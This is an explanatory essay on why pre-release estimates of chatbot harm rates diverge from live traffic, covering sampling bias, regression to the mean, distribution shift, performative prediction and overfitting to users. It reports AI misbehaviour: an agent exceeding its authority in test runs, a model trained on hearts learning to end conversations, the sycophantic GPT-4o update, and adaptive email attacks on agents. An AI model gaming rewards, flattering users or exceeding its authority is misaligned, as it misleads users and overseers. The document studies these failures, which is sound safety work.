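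Williams and colleagues don't report how much traffic each filter removed, so nobody outside OpenAI can put real numbers into the formula. Their comparison of forecasts with live rates doesn't help either, because they measured the live rates in the same filtered traffic. If harm were ten times as common in temporary chats, the forecast and the live rate would both leave out that harm, and the forecast could still look accurate.

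The filters can also change. Williams and colleagues mention that privacy updates could alter which conversations are available. Suppose a tenth of the sampled turns come from emotional conversations with a harm rate of 110 per 100,000, and the rest have a rate of 10, so the overall rate is 20. If the company then makes its temporary-chat button easier to find and all the emotional conversations move to temporary chats, the measured rate falls from 20 to 10, even though the model and the requests haven't changed.

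### What reweighting can repair

If the developer knows how the sample differs from all traffic, weighting can correct for some of the difference. Suppose that 30% of all turns take place at night but only 20% of the sampled ones do, because people use temporary chats more at night. The sample shows 40 harmful turns per 100,000 at night and 10 during the day. The uncorrected rate is

0.2 × 40 + 0.8 × 10 = 16 per 100,000.

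With the true shares of night and day, it is

0.3 × 40 + 0.7 × 10 = 19 per 100,000.

This correction works only if the missing night-time turns resemble the sampled ones. If people open temporary chats because of what they are about to discuss, the two will differ, and we can't tell by how much from the time of day. Reweighting also can't account for groups that are missing from the sample altogether, such as API customers.

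Medical records show how large the remaining error can be. They sometimes also supply what is missing for chatbots, the outcomes of people who refused. Zheng, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Requirement for written informed consent and selection bias*, studied 2,202 men having their first prostate biopsy at a US veterans' hospital. The hospital's ethics board let the researchers read every man's records without written consent. The men had also been asked to join another study, which did require written consent, and 56% agreed. The biopsy found cancer in 58% of the men who consented and 69% of those who didn't. Put into the formula, this gives

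0.56 × 58% + 0.44 × 69% ≈ 63%,

so researchers who studied only the men who consented would have underestimated the cancer rate by five percentage points.

Even after adjustment for age, race and test results, the odds of cancer were 59% lower among the men who consented. When Zheng and colleagues analysed Black and non-Black patients separately, the odds were 22% lower among Black patients, a difference that could have been due to chance, and 47% lower among non-Black patients. The combined gap is oddly larger than the gap in either group, so its exact size is doubtful. Still, the researchers knew far more about these men than a chatbot developer usually knows about its users, and adjusting for what they knew didn't make the two groups alike. The men who refused were also turning down a blood test and questionnaires, which demand more of people than the use of existing records does.

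### Do people with sensitive or harmful purposes opt out more?

No published study appears to compare the conversations of people who opt out of training with those of people who don't. The closest is a survey by Kwesi and colleagues. Among participants asked about each practice, 14% had opted out of training for emotional conversations and 35% had used a chatbot without logging in. About a third of all participants said that privacy controls, particularly deletion, let them be more honest. This suggests that people later delete some of the most sensitive conversations. But everyone in the survey used chatbots for emotional support, so it can't show whether they opt out more than other people do.

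People also decide whether to opt out for reasons unrelated to how sensitive their conversations are. In a small study described in *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (2026), one participant was happy to share conversations for training after removing most of the personal details. Another wanted to opt out but decided to keep sharing after reading the explanation of the setting.

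Researchers know more about who refuses to share health records. *Opt-In and Opt-Out Consent Procedures* (de Man, Wieland-Jorna and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 15 studies. In one, researchers sought consent from 1,129 mothers, randomly split into two groups, to link their children's vaccination and hospital records. Only 21% of mothers who had to opt in did so, while 96% of those who were included unless they opted out stayed in.

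People who actively consent are often healthier or better off than those who don't. In a Dutch study of an epilepsy drug, patients who also took antidepressants were about twice as likely not to consent. In a New Zealand breast cancer registry, 13% of patients who didn't consent had cancer that had spread to other parts of the body, compared with 3% of those who did, though some of the patients without consent may never have received the form. *Ethical issues in implementation research* describes a randomised comparison in an angina study, where 38% of people attended a clinic under an opt-in system and 50% under opt-out. The opt-out group was in poorer health, which suggests that requiring people to opt in had kept sicker people away.

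ChatGPT's setting works like the opt-out studies, where bias seems to be smaller. Only one opt-out study in the review compared the health of people who refused with that of people who didn't. It found no significant difference, but only about 80 people had refused, so it could easily have missed a modest one. A low refusal rate also limits the bias. If 4% of traffic is missing, those conversations would need 26 times the harm rate of the rest to double the overall rate. If 14% is missing, about eight times would be enough. People who volunteer their conversations for public datasets such as WildChat are closer to the opt-in groups.

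The most worrying medical evidence for chatbots comes from mental health. *Delivery and delay of guideline pharmacological, psychological, and social interventions for adults* describes a pilot in a Dutch psychiatric rehabilitation unit, where researchers asked 15 patients for permission to use their records. Six refused, and patients with severe paranoid symptoms were overrepresented among them. One of OpenAI's 20 categories covers replies that reinforce delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs. If people with such beliefs are more likely to distrust a chatbot company and opt out, the measured rate in this category would be too low. The pilot was far too small to estimate the size of the effect, and its patients were asked directly by a researcher, whereas chatbot users have to find a setting in an app.

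Health records are a much weaker guide to harmful use, since patients rarely have a crime to hide from researchers. Someone planning a fraud has an obvious reason to use temporary chats or delete their conversations. But a lawyer may opt out to protect ordinary client work, and many people with bad intentions may never look at the settings. Filtered samples could plausibly understate misuse, but nobody has shown that they do, and the effect could be small. The bias could go either way for failures such as inventing a tool's results, because it depends on which tasks people bring to the excluded chats.

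### Samples picked by a signal

Developers sometimes select conversations using a signal that something went wrong, such as a complaint, a classifier's warning or a change in the user's mood. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI used models to search past ChatGPT conversations for users whose sentiment had worsened, and then to assess whether something ChatGPT did wrong might have caused the change. These conversations were about twice as likely to contain violations of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave.

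This search can find failures that a grader who read only the reply would miss. One person asked ChatGPT for a program to delete certain data from a spreadsheet, but the request didn't make clear whether to remove individual cells or entire rows. ChatGPT wrote code that deleted entire rows without checking or making a backup. The code fit one reading of the request, so the mistake showed only when the person ran it and complained of losing all the data.

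Other discoveries depended on luck. In one conversation, ChatGPT rewrote a message asking someone for a gift card, a common request in romance scams. The search found it because the message described the sender's distress, which looked like a sign that the user was upset. The search might have missed a calmer scam message. It is also likely to miss failures that please the user, as may happen when a chatbot agrees with someone's unfounded suspicion about a colleague.

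A signal can help a developer find failures without showing how common they are. Suppose that 2% of all conversations contain a violation, that 5% show worsening sentiment, and that violations are twice as common in that 5% as in the rest. The violation rate is then about 3.8% in the conversations with worsening sentiment and 1.9% in the others. A reviewer who reads only the conversations with worsening sentiment finds twice as many violations per hour as one who reads the others, but misses about 90% of all violations. A developer who used the 3.8% rate to estimate the overall rate would overestimate it by a factor of nearly two.

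Classifier warnings and user reports also produce a biased sample, and the bias can change over time. If the developer makes its feedback button more prominent, reports of mistakes will rise even if the model makes no more of them. Users also report only the mistakes they notice. A doctor may spot a wrong dose that a patient would believe. To estimate how often a problem occurs, the developer also has to sample conversations that had no warning or report, as in stratified sampling.

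### Why a new model can look better on old failures

Hard-case sets are also subject to regression to the mean. When a developer chooses conversations because a model failed on them, the set will include some that are difficult for that model and some that it failed by chance. On a second attempt, the model will usually succeed on the ones it failed by chance, so its score improves even though the model hasn't changed.

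Suppose a developer tests an old model on 10,000 prefixes. The model always fails on 100 of them and has a 1% chance of failing on each of the others. It will fail about 199 times, and the developer makes those 199 cases into a hard-case set. If the developer runs the same model on that set, it will fail on about 101 cases, or 51%, because nearly all the failures that were due to chance won't recur.

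Suppose a new model is equally unreliable but has different weak points. It always fails on a different 100 prefixes, scattered at random among the 10,000, and on 1% of the rest. The hard-case set contains nearly all the old model's weak points but hardly any of the new one's, so the new model will fail on only about four of its cases, or 2%. It seems far safer than the old model, yet both fail on about 2% of the full 10,000.

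OpenAI's results don't clearly show regression to the mean. Between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, failure rates fell in eight of the nine hard-case categories and stayed at zero in the ninth. In live traffic, three of the nine became more common: sexual content by 67%, violent wrongdoing by about a quarter, and graphic violence very slightly. Regression to the mean could have made GPT-5.2's hard-case scores too favourable. But the deployment simulation, which doesn't select conversations for failure, also wrongly predicted a fall in those three categories, so the mismatch probably had another cause. One release earlier, GPT-5.1 did worse than GPT-5 in eight of the nine hard-case categories, although regression to the mean alone would have made it look better. Four categories became less common in live traffic with that release.

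The effect also depends on which models' failures went into the set, which OpenAI doesn't specify. If the failures came from a model older than both models being compared, the two may benefit about equally. The same uncertainty affects OpenAI's set of factual errors, which users of earlier models had flagged. On this set, GPT-5.5's individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's, but its replies contained an error only 3% less often because it made more claims per reply. If many of the flagged errors were GPT-5.4's own, the comparison favours GPT-5.5.

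Rerunning the old model removes the part of the advantage due to luck, but the set still concentrates on the old model's weak points. A fairer comparison would add the new model's failures, found by replaying the same random prefixes. In the example, the combined set would contain about 400 cases, and each model would fail on about 26% of them.

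## How use changes after a model is released

Even if a developer could sample every conversation, it would learn only what people asked the previous model. Once the new model is released, people may ask for different things, or ask for the same things differently. Statisticians call this distribution shift, meaning that the traffic the model receives differs from the traffic used to build the test.

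### What can change

The mix of requests can change even if people still ask each kind of question in the same way. When schools reopen in September, for example, a chatbot gets more requests about essays and fewer about holiday plans.

What counts as a harmful reply can also change, because the company rewrites its policy or because the facts change. If a regulator withdraws a heart drug in June, a reply recommending the usual dose becomes dangerous, even if it was acceptable in May. Policy can also depend on who is asking. In its GPT-6 Astra system card, OpenAI describes stricter thresholds for users it believes are under 18, on subjects such as sexual content and eating disorders. If its software began to classify more users as under 18, more of the same replies would violate its policy.

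Users adapt to a new model as they find out what it does well. Someone who discovers that it is good at reading contracts will send it more of them. Abusers adapt too. When the new model refuses a request, they reword it until the model complies, or they give up.

Some changes in use come from events unrelated to a model's release, such as schools reopening or regulators withdrawing a drug. But users and abusers also react to the release itself, and a sample collected beforehand can't contain their reaction.

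### Same model, higher rate

Suppose that 2% of a chatbot's turns concern mental health, that harm occurs there at 300 per 100,000, and that the rate everywhere else is 5 per 100,000. The overall rate is

0.02 × 300 + 0.98 × 5 = 10.9 per 100,000.

If the share of mental-health turns doubles to 4%, the rate becomes

0.04 × 300 + 0.96 × 5 = 16.8 per 100,000.

The rate has risen by 54%, although the model answers every kind of question exactly as it did before. A developer who looked only at the total might blame the new model.

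Reweighting the old sample gives the right answer here only if the developer knows that the new share is 4%. Before release, the developer has to guess the share, but it can at least publish a range of estimates. A share of 1% would give about 8 per 100,000, and a share of 6% would give about 23.

The old sample also has to contain enough of the requests that are about to become common. In 200,000 turns, about 4,000 would concern mental health, and 12 of those would be harmful. Doubling the weight of the mental health turns raises the standard error from 2.3 to 3.8 per 100,000, which is tolerable. But if a kind of request made up only 20 of the 200,000 turns, its harm rate could still be as high as about 14% even if none of the 20 were harmful. Reweighting can't account for a kind of request that is missing from the old sample.

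Even with the correct share for each category, a forecast can be wrong if the new requests differ from the old ones within the same category. If the additional mental-health turns came from people in acute crisis, and the model failed on those turns at a rate of 600 per 100,000 instead of 300, the overall rate would be 22.8, but the reweighted forecast would still be 16.8.

### When a release changes its own test data

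*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies models that change the data used to evaluate them. In its example, a bank predicts that a borrower may default and so charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. The paper calls such predictions performative. Releasing a chatbot can create the same problem by changing what users ask, even if the chatbot predicts nothing about them.

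Their notation also describes deployment simulation. Let *D*(*θ*) be the distribution of data that arises when model *θ* is in use. The decoupled performative risk is

DPR(*θ*, *θ′*) = the average loss of model *θ′* on data from *D*(*θ*).

If the loss is 1 for a harmful reply and 0 for any other, this average is a harm rate. A simulation that runs candidate *X* on the traffic of an older model *Y* estimates DPR(*Y*, *X*). The live rate is DPR(*X*, *X*), which Perdomo and colleagues call the performative risk of *X*. Copying the live product perfectly in the simulation would not remove the difference between the two, because the traffic would still come from *Y*.

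The framework assumes that the same model produces the same data whenever a company deploys it. But real traffic also changes with the news and the seasons, so the difference a developer measures combines the effect of the release with the effects of other changes in the meantime.

Many companies respond to changing data by retraining on the latest batch. Perdomo and colleagues show when repeated retraining converges. In their simplest example, a model predicts a coin toss whose bias depends partly on the model's own score. Suppose the right parameter would be 0.20 if the score had no effect, and that using a model raises the right parameter by a fifth of that model's parameter. Successive rounds of retraining then give 0.20, 0.24 and 0.248, and approach 0.25. Each round uses data that the previous model influenced, but the parameter changes less each time.

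Retraining is guaranteed to converge only if the loss is smooth and strongly convex and the data respond only weakly to changes in the model. A count of harmful replies isn't a smooth loss, and nobody has shown that chatbot users respond weakly, so the theorem doesn't guarantee convergence here. But a developer that replays the previous model's traffic assumes, as the theorem does, that a small change in the model causes only a small change in what people ask.

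A forecast can also change the outcome directly. Perdomo (2025) proved in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that social events can always be predicted accurately, however much the predictions influence the data, but that accurate predictions are often undesirable. An overview also called *Performative Prediction* (2023) gives the example of traffic forecasts, which can be self-defeating. If a simulation warns that replies encouraging self-harm will triple, and the developer fixes the model, the warning will look wrong after release even though it led to the fix. A company that cared only about its forecasting record would have a reason to leave the fault unfixed. To score forecasts fairly, the developer has to re-run the simulation on the repaired model and compare that forecast with live traffic.

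### How much of GPT-5.4's error came from changed use

After GPT-5.4's release, Williams and colleagues could work out how much of their forecast error came from changes in the conversations. They had already run GPT-5.4 on prefixes from GPT-5.2's traffic to make the forecast. They now ran it on prefixes from its own live traffic as well. This splits the error into two factors:

live rate ÷ forecast = (live rate ÷ re-run on GPT-5.4's traffic) × (re-run on GPT-5.4's traffic ÷ re-run on GPT-5.2's traffic).

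The left-hand factor compares results for the same model on the same conversations, so any difference comes from a mismatch between the test environment and the live product. In the right-hand factor, only the source of the conversations changes. The two factors can cancel, so if the test environment halves the measured rate and the older conversations double it, the forecast will match the real rate despite both errors.

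Differences between the test environment and the live product caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect copy of the live product, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The forecast for calculator hacking was too low by a factor of 21, so the environment must account for a factor of at least eight. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that they generated replies through different software from the live product's, a difference they say they have since corrected.

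This is good news for the method, because engineers can fix software more easily than they can predict what people will ask. It's also the best available evidence that use can change only modestly between two releases. But an error by a factor of 2.5 is still large for a safety forecast, since a developer that expected 40,000 harmful replies per billion could get 100,000.

The split also assumes that the environment affects both re-runs equally. If the simulated browser rarely gave GPT-5.4 an opportunity for calculator hacking, both re-runs would show a low rate even if GPT-5.4's users had begun to ask more questions that provoke it. A better environment might therefore show effects of changed use that the faulty one missed.

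The split also can't separate a seasonal change in the mix from users' reactions to GPT-5.4. OpenAI raises the concern that people will adapt to what a new model can do, but doesn't measure that effect on its own. The calculation leaves out changes in what counts as harm, because the same graders labelled all three sets of replies.

### Variation from week to week

Conversations with a model can change even when the model doesn't. Williams and colleagues compared how much weekly rates varied within each deployment with how much they changed from one deployment to the next. At the median, rates varied more within a deployment than between adjacent ones, but above the 75th percentile they varied more between deployments, so the largest changes tended to come with a new model.

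The researchers left out GPT-5.4 because their data covered too little of its time in use, and they dropped weeks with unusually small samples. They also warn that OpenAI updated the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before every conversation) and made other adjustments while the models were live. Some of the variation within a deployment may therefore reflect changes in the product rather than in its users.

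Chance probably contributes too. The roughly 200,000 conversations from GPT-5.2 cover just over seven weeks, or about 27,000 a week if evenly spread. A harm that occurs at 10 per 100,000 would appear fewer than three times in an average week, so its observed weekly rate could easily double or halve with no change in the model, the users or the system prompt.

Williams and colleagues suggest that forecasts based on recent conversations may be better than those based on a long historical window. Their GPT-5.2 sample included Christmas and New Year, while the live traffic they were forecasting came from 12 to 26 March.

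### New tools, new users and always-on agents

Williams and colleagues found that changed use had a modest effect, but they tested a favourable case. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 were successive reasoning models in the same chat product, and they applied the same filters to both sets of traffic. The researchers say their results aren't evidence that the method can withstand a sudden change in what a model can do.

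If a new agent can make payments and the earlier model couldn't, the old traffic contains people asking whether an invoice looks right but nobody telling the model to pay it. Replaying that traffic shows how well the new agent answers the question, but not how often it pays the wrong supplier. Sampling more old conversations or oversampling the risky ones won't help.

OpenAI faced this problem in September 2026 when it launched dots, always-on agents that have their own cloud computer and work for a user across email, text messages and Slack. It relied largely on tests written for the purpose. In one, OpenAI gave the agent an initial task, several related tasks and a final task, and changed what the agent was authorised to do during the run, often without telling it. The agent exceeded its authority in a moderately serious way in 8.6% of runs with five tasks between the first and last, and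 in 19.7% of runs with ten.

The number of tasks alone may not explain the increase. If every task carried the same independent risk, 8.6% over seven tasks would imply about 1.3% per task, and twelve tasks would give about 14%. The observed 19.7% suggests that risk per task may grow as an agent accumulates history, although chance or harder combinations of tasks could also explain it. A replay that cuts each session after a single request and grades one response would miss any such growth. The test scenarios are artificial, so the 19.7% does not measure how often dots exceed their authority for real users.

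New groups of users can also make a sample of past traffic unrepresentative. If a school system gave a chatbot to a million fourteen-year-olds, the developer could learn little about how they would use it from a sample of adult office workers, however it weighted the sample. Even within one company, employees' requests change over time. When OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra by replaying its employees' coding tasks, more of the model's reasoning concerned grading or monitoring than in the earlier test of GPT-5.6. OpenAI attributes the increase to a shift in the conversations.

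### Harm that builds up over many turns

A prefix may contain thirty earlier turns, so deployment simulation tests how a candidate behaves late in a long conversation. But the older model wrote all the earlier replies, and those replies influenced what the user said next.

Suppose that in 1% of the older model's turns, the user has come to treat the chatbot as their only friend. The candidate model encourages dependence in 500 of every 100,000 such turns and in 5 of every 100,000 others, so replaying the older model's traffic gives a rate of about 10 per 100,000. Because the candidate is slightly more flattering from the first message, such turns make up 3% of its traffic once it is live. The rate is then about 20 per 100,000, a difference that no single reply in the replay would have revealed.

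The error split is somewhat reassuring here. GPT-5.4's own traffic includes the situations it had led its users into, so any such build-up would appear as an effect of changed conversations, and that effect never exceeded a factor of about 2.5. However, the live sample covers only days 7 to 21 after release, so it would capture little of a dependence on a chatbot that develops over six months.

OpenAI also runs tests in which a simulated user, designed to be difficult, talks with the model about self-harm, emotional reliance or other mental-health problems. The simulated user responds to the model's replies, and the grader checks every reply instead of only the last. These tests can reveal conversations that go wrong gradually. Like hard-case sets, they can't show how often this happens in real use.

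### Abusers who learn the defences

Social media companies had to deal with deliberate adaptation before chatbot developers did. When a filter blocks a slur, people replace letters with numerals, insert spaces, or agree on an innocent substitute. *DriftGuard* (2026), which proposes a system for updating toxicity filters, points out that coded abuse can increase while the text as a whole changes very little. If coded insults rise from 10 to 100 in every 100,000 posts, this abuse has grown tenfold, but more than 99.9% of posts are unaffected. Its system therefore monitors changes in particular kinds of abuse and in posts where the filter has low confidence, as well as in the text overall. When it detects a change that matters for safety, it retrains the filter on selected difficult posts instead of a random batch of recent ones.

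Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022) report in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* that when OpenAI built a classifier to detect harmful text, models trained on public datasets did badly on the company's production traffic. The public examples were usually short and often came from Twitter or Wikipedia, while OpenAI's users wrote much longer prompts, many of which included worked examples for the model to imitate. One version of the classifier gave high hate scores to text containing a hash sign, probably because so many of its hateful training examples were tweets.

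The researchers trained the classifier on three successively larger collections and tested each version on production traffic. The scores are areas under the precision–recall curve, which is essentially the same as average precision.

| Training data | Hate | Harassment | Self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 90,000 public examples | 41.7% | 25.8% | 6.3% |
| The same, plus 69,000 synthetic examples | 55.1% | 32.6% | 8.6% |
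| All of these, plus 60,000 production examples | 84.3% | 45.3% | 62.1% |

The production examples helped far more than a similar number of synthetic ones, so more data alone doesn't explain the improvement. The test examples also came from production traffic, so the table shows the value of matching the data to its intended use, but not how long the advantage lasts once people change how they write.

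To keep up with changes in use, Markov and colleagues repeatedly drew a large random batch of production text, scored it with the latest classifier and chose a small part for people to label. They picked some examples at random, some for their high scores, and some for scores near 0.5, where the classifier was least certain. They adjusted the proportions as the traffic changed. About 40% of the examples chosen this way were harmful, compared with 3.4% of a purely random selection.

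This method can still miss a new code word. In the experiments, each round selected about 2,000 examples from 500,000. If ten in every 100,000 messages use the new word, about 50 of the 500,000 contain it. But if the classifier rates the word as harmless, only random selection can find it, and even 2,000 random picks would have only about a one in five chance of including such a message. The 2022 classifier also did poorly on altered spellings such as "D3ath". Newer models probably read those easily, but an innocent word with a secret meaning has no odd spelling to detect.

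Replayed conversations can underestimate how often attacks will succeed, because the attacks in them were aimed at an older model. Suppose one turn in 10,000 is an attack and the candidate gives in to 2% of the old attacks. The replay forecasts 0.2 successful attacks per 100,000 turns. If attackers find a new technique within a month that works 30% of the time, the live rate will be 3 per 100,000, fifteen times the forecast. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) treats adversarial attacks as a kind of performative prediction because people change their inputs in response to the model.

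Developers can test for adaptation by letting an attacker learn during the test. In one of its tests of dots, OpenAI had an attacking model repeatedly revise a malicious email using feedback on the agent's response to each version. None of 2,638 valid attempts succeeded. This is stronger evidence than a replay of old attacks, though thousands of people with months to experiment may find approaches that one attacking model doesn't.

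### Keeping the measurement current

Using the most recent conversations is the easiest remedy for a company with plenty of traffic. Suppose the rate is about 10 per 100,000 and is rising by 1 every week. A sample of 200,000 turns spread over the last eight weeks is on average four weeks out of date, so its estimate is about 4 too low. Taking all 200,000 from the last week reduces that bias to about 0.5 and leaves the standard error at 2.2. A small company that can collect only 25,000 turns a week has to choose between the larger bias of an eight-week sample and a standard error of more than 6 from a single week. A single week can also be unusual, and none of these samples includes anyone's reaction to the new model.

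With a rolling refresh, a developer replaces part of its test set at regular intervals. It should also keep some older conversations, and run the old and new models on both the older and newer conversations. Otherwise, if a new model and a new test set arrive together and the score changes, nobody can tell which caused it. Frequent refreshes keep the test closer to current use, but a model can still become tuned to the users who supply the conversations.

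A staged release lets a developer observe how people change their use of a model before everyone has it. OpenAI first restricted use of GPT-6 Astra inside the company, then made it more widely available to employees as a coding agent. OpenAI says this experience shaped the safeguards for the public release. Employees had also used dots before launch, and OpenAI replayed 5,000 of their requests to measure how often its automatic reviewer would block an action.

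But employees aren't typical users. A developer could learn more by giving the candidate to a randomly chosen 1% of the public while everyone else keeps the old model. News and seasons affect both groups, so any difference in what they ask, beyond what chance would produce, would come from the model. The developer could then run the candidate on prefixes from each group to measure how much that difference affects the rate of harmful replies. If the trial yields 200,000 turns and 20 harmful replies, the 95% interval for that rate runs from about 6 to 15 per 100,000, which is narrow enough to detect a large increase but not a small one. The trial would also miss habits that change slowly and techniques that abusers discover only after the full release.

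Some changes will therefore appear only after the full launch, so the developer has to keep sampling live traffic. Suppose that harassment rises from 50 to 80 per 100,000 turns between the first month and the third. The developer can apply the current grader to replies it kept from the first month. If the rate for those replies is now also 80, the rules or the grader have changed. If it is still 50, the developer can run the current model, with its current system prompt, on the first month's prefixes. A rate near 80 would suggest that the model or its instructions had changed, and a rate near 50 would suggest a change in what people ask. By the time the developer runs these tests, users will already have received the extra harassing replies, 300,000 for every billion turns.

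## Overfitting a model to the users it already had

Even a sample drawn yesterday contains only people who already use the product. If a developer trains, selects and tests its models on those people's conversations, the resulting model may work better for the recorded users and requests than for others. This is overfitting to past users, and it can happen in three ways. The developer may test a model on conversations that it also used for training. It may compare so many candidates on one fixed test that the winner scores best partly by luck. Or people whom the model serves badly may leave, so that the next sample comes mostly from people it suits and makes the tuning look successful.

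### Training and testing on the same conversations

Suppose the company trains its next model on the conversation of the tenant who wanted a frightening letter, with a corrected reply that leaves out the landlord's children. The model will then probably pass a test on her second message, whether or not it has learned to refuse similar requests from other people. If a tenth of the prefixes in a test were also in the training data, and the model produced harm at 2 per 100,000 on those and 20 on the rest, the measured rate would be

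0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 20 = 18.2 per 100,000.

A small overlap does little damage, but a complete one would make this model look ten times as safe as it is.

Williams and colleagues took their prefixes from users whose conversations OpenAI may also use for training, so the same conversation could be used for both training and evaluation unless OpenAI keeps the two sets separate. The researchers' error analysis suggests that any effect of this overlap was limited. If GPT-5.4 had memorized GPT-5.2's conversations, it would have misbehaved more often on prefixes from its own traffic, which didn't exist when OpenAI trained it. Switching prefixes never changed a misbehavior rate by more than a factor of about 2.5, although changes in what people asked could have hidden part of the effect.

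### Training on hearts

A developer can also train on users' reactions to replies. Users of the Meta AI chatbot can add a heart to a reply, and do so about once in 1,000 replies. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model on a million examples to predict which replies would earn a heart. At first they used this predictor only as a test. They used it to score ten versions of the chatbot, none trained directly to earn hearts, on a fixed set of 10,000 prompts. The scores correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts when real users tried each version.

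The researchers then made the predictor's score one of the rewards in training. In a live comparison, the version with the strongest heart reward received 28% more hearts than the version without it. Its helpfulness score fell by 16%, its safety score also fell, and the share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%. People often give a heart at the end of a friendly conversation, so the model had learned to end conversations. When one user typed gibberish, it said goodbye repeatedly. Per million replies, the change added about 280 hearts and 20,800 replies containing "bye". A weaker heart reward produced 9.7% more hearts and lowered helpfulness by 4%.

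The predictor correctly predicted that hearts would increase. Meta could see the damage only because it had separate measures of helpfulness and safety, and Han and colleagues advise against using the predictor alone to approve releases. Hearts also come disproportionately from certain kinds of conversation, such as emotional bonding with the chatbot and personal writing. Tuning the model to get more hearts changes everyone's replies to suit the few users who react.

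Users sometimes reward replies that may be bad for them. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) looked at real conversations with the potential to disempower people, for example by weakening their judgement. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than the baseline rate when that potential was moderate or severe. The ratings cover whole conversations, so they don't show which reply people liked or whether they would have liked a better one more. In an earlier experiment with simulated users, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) found that training on their feedback could produce harmful behavior targeted at particular users. An average satisfaction score could easily miss harm limited to those users.

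### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI ran into the same problem when it updated GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model at the time. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the training included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with fresher data and changes to memory. Each change looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear.

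Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, a New York Times investigation, that engineers made many versions of the update and picked the handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety. OpenAI then tested these on some of its users, who preferred the replies of a version known internally as HH and were more likely to come back to it daily.

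OpenAI's offline tests also looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some of the expert testers who talk with each model before release thought this one "felt" slightly off. OpenAI says its hands-on testing didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, but three employees told the Times that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss it. OpenAI trusted the users' reactions and released the update.

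The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. When someone asked mockingly about opening a soggy cereal café, it replied that the idea "has potential". OpenAI changed the system prompt late on Sunday and on Monday began a rollback to the previous version that took about 24 hours. That version, from late March, had similar faults. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic.

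OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and let problems with behavior, such as deception, hallucination or personality, block a release even when live comparisons look good. It also promised to give more weight to expert testers' impressions, to try some updates on volunteers first, and to publish the known limitations of even small updates.

The case is a loose example of training and testing on the same material, a problem that could arise here even without reusing any individual conversation. OpenAI trained the model partly to win users' approval and then judged it partly by users' approval, so it couldn't learn from the live comparison that approval was a poor guide. Luck among the many versions probably doesn't explain the result, because OpenAI traced the behavior to the training and users did seem to prefer HH. OpenAI also withdrew the update too quickly for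 dissatisfied users to leave and change the next sample, although choosing models by how often people return could have that effect over time. Replaying ordinary conversations might have caught the problem if OpenAI had also used a grader that looked for sycophancy.

### The luckiest of twenty candidates

A developer can overfit to a test without training on it, by using it to choose among candidate models. Suppose that 20 candidates are equally safe, each with a true rate of 20 harmful replies per 100,000, and the developer measures each on a different random sample of 100,000 turns. The counts will vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 4.5, and the lowest of the 20 will average about 12. If the developer releases that candidate and publishes its score, the reported rate will be about 40% too low. Regression to the mean can similarly make a new model look safer than it is on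 a hard-case set.

Running every candidate on the same prefixes usually weakens this effect. If the sample happens to contain few difficult prefixes, all the scores fall together and no candidate gains an advantage. Let *r* be the true rate, *s* the standard deviation of each score, and *ρ* the correlation between the candidates' chance errors. For 20 candidates,

expected best score ≈ *r* − 1.87 × *s* × √(1 − *ρ*).

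The benefit of sharing the prefixes depends on where the failures come from. In each case below, every candidate has a true rate of 20 per 100,000.

| How the failures arise | *ρ* | Average best score |
|---|---|---|
| Every prefix causes harm once in 5,000 replies | 0 | 12 |
| 40 in 100,000 prefixes cause harm half the time | 0.5 | 14 |
| 20 in 100,000 prefixes always cause harm | 1 | 20 |

When the candidates differ, choosing the one with the best score is still useful. If their true rates vary about as much as the chance errors, and the errors are independent, the winner will on average score about 8 and have a true rate of about 14. It is safer than the typical candidate but less safe than its score implies.

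### Many private versions on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, a public website run by LMArena, ranks models by letting people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta had tested 27 private versions there before releasing its Llama 4 models. A company that tests many versions and publishes only the best score benefits from luck in the same way as the developer with 20 candidates.

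To demonstrate this, the researchers secretly submitted two identical copies of a model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* points out that the margins of error overlap. A gap this large would appear by chance about a quarter of the time, but that also supports the researchers' argument, because a company could publish the higher score without improving the model. With the same margins of error, the best of 27 identical copies would score just over 20 points too high on average.

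LMArena estimates the effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and says it disappears as people cast new votes. The researchers' larger estimates are shaky, because one passage of their paper gives a gain of about 100 points from ten versions and another gives 50 points from twenty. LMArena objects that both figures come from a simulation with an arbitrary spread of scores. Both sides have an interest in the dispute, since several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. The software developer Simon Willison complained that LMArena, in its first replies, ignored the main point, that companies could hide their losing versions. LMArena has since said that if more than ten models were in testing at once, it will mark a model's score as provisional until the model has 2,000 fresh votes.

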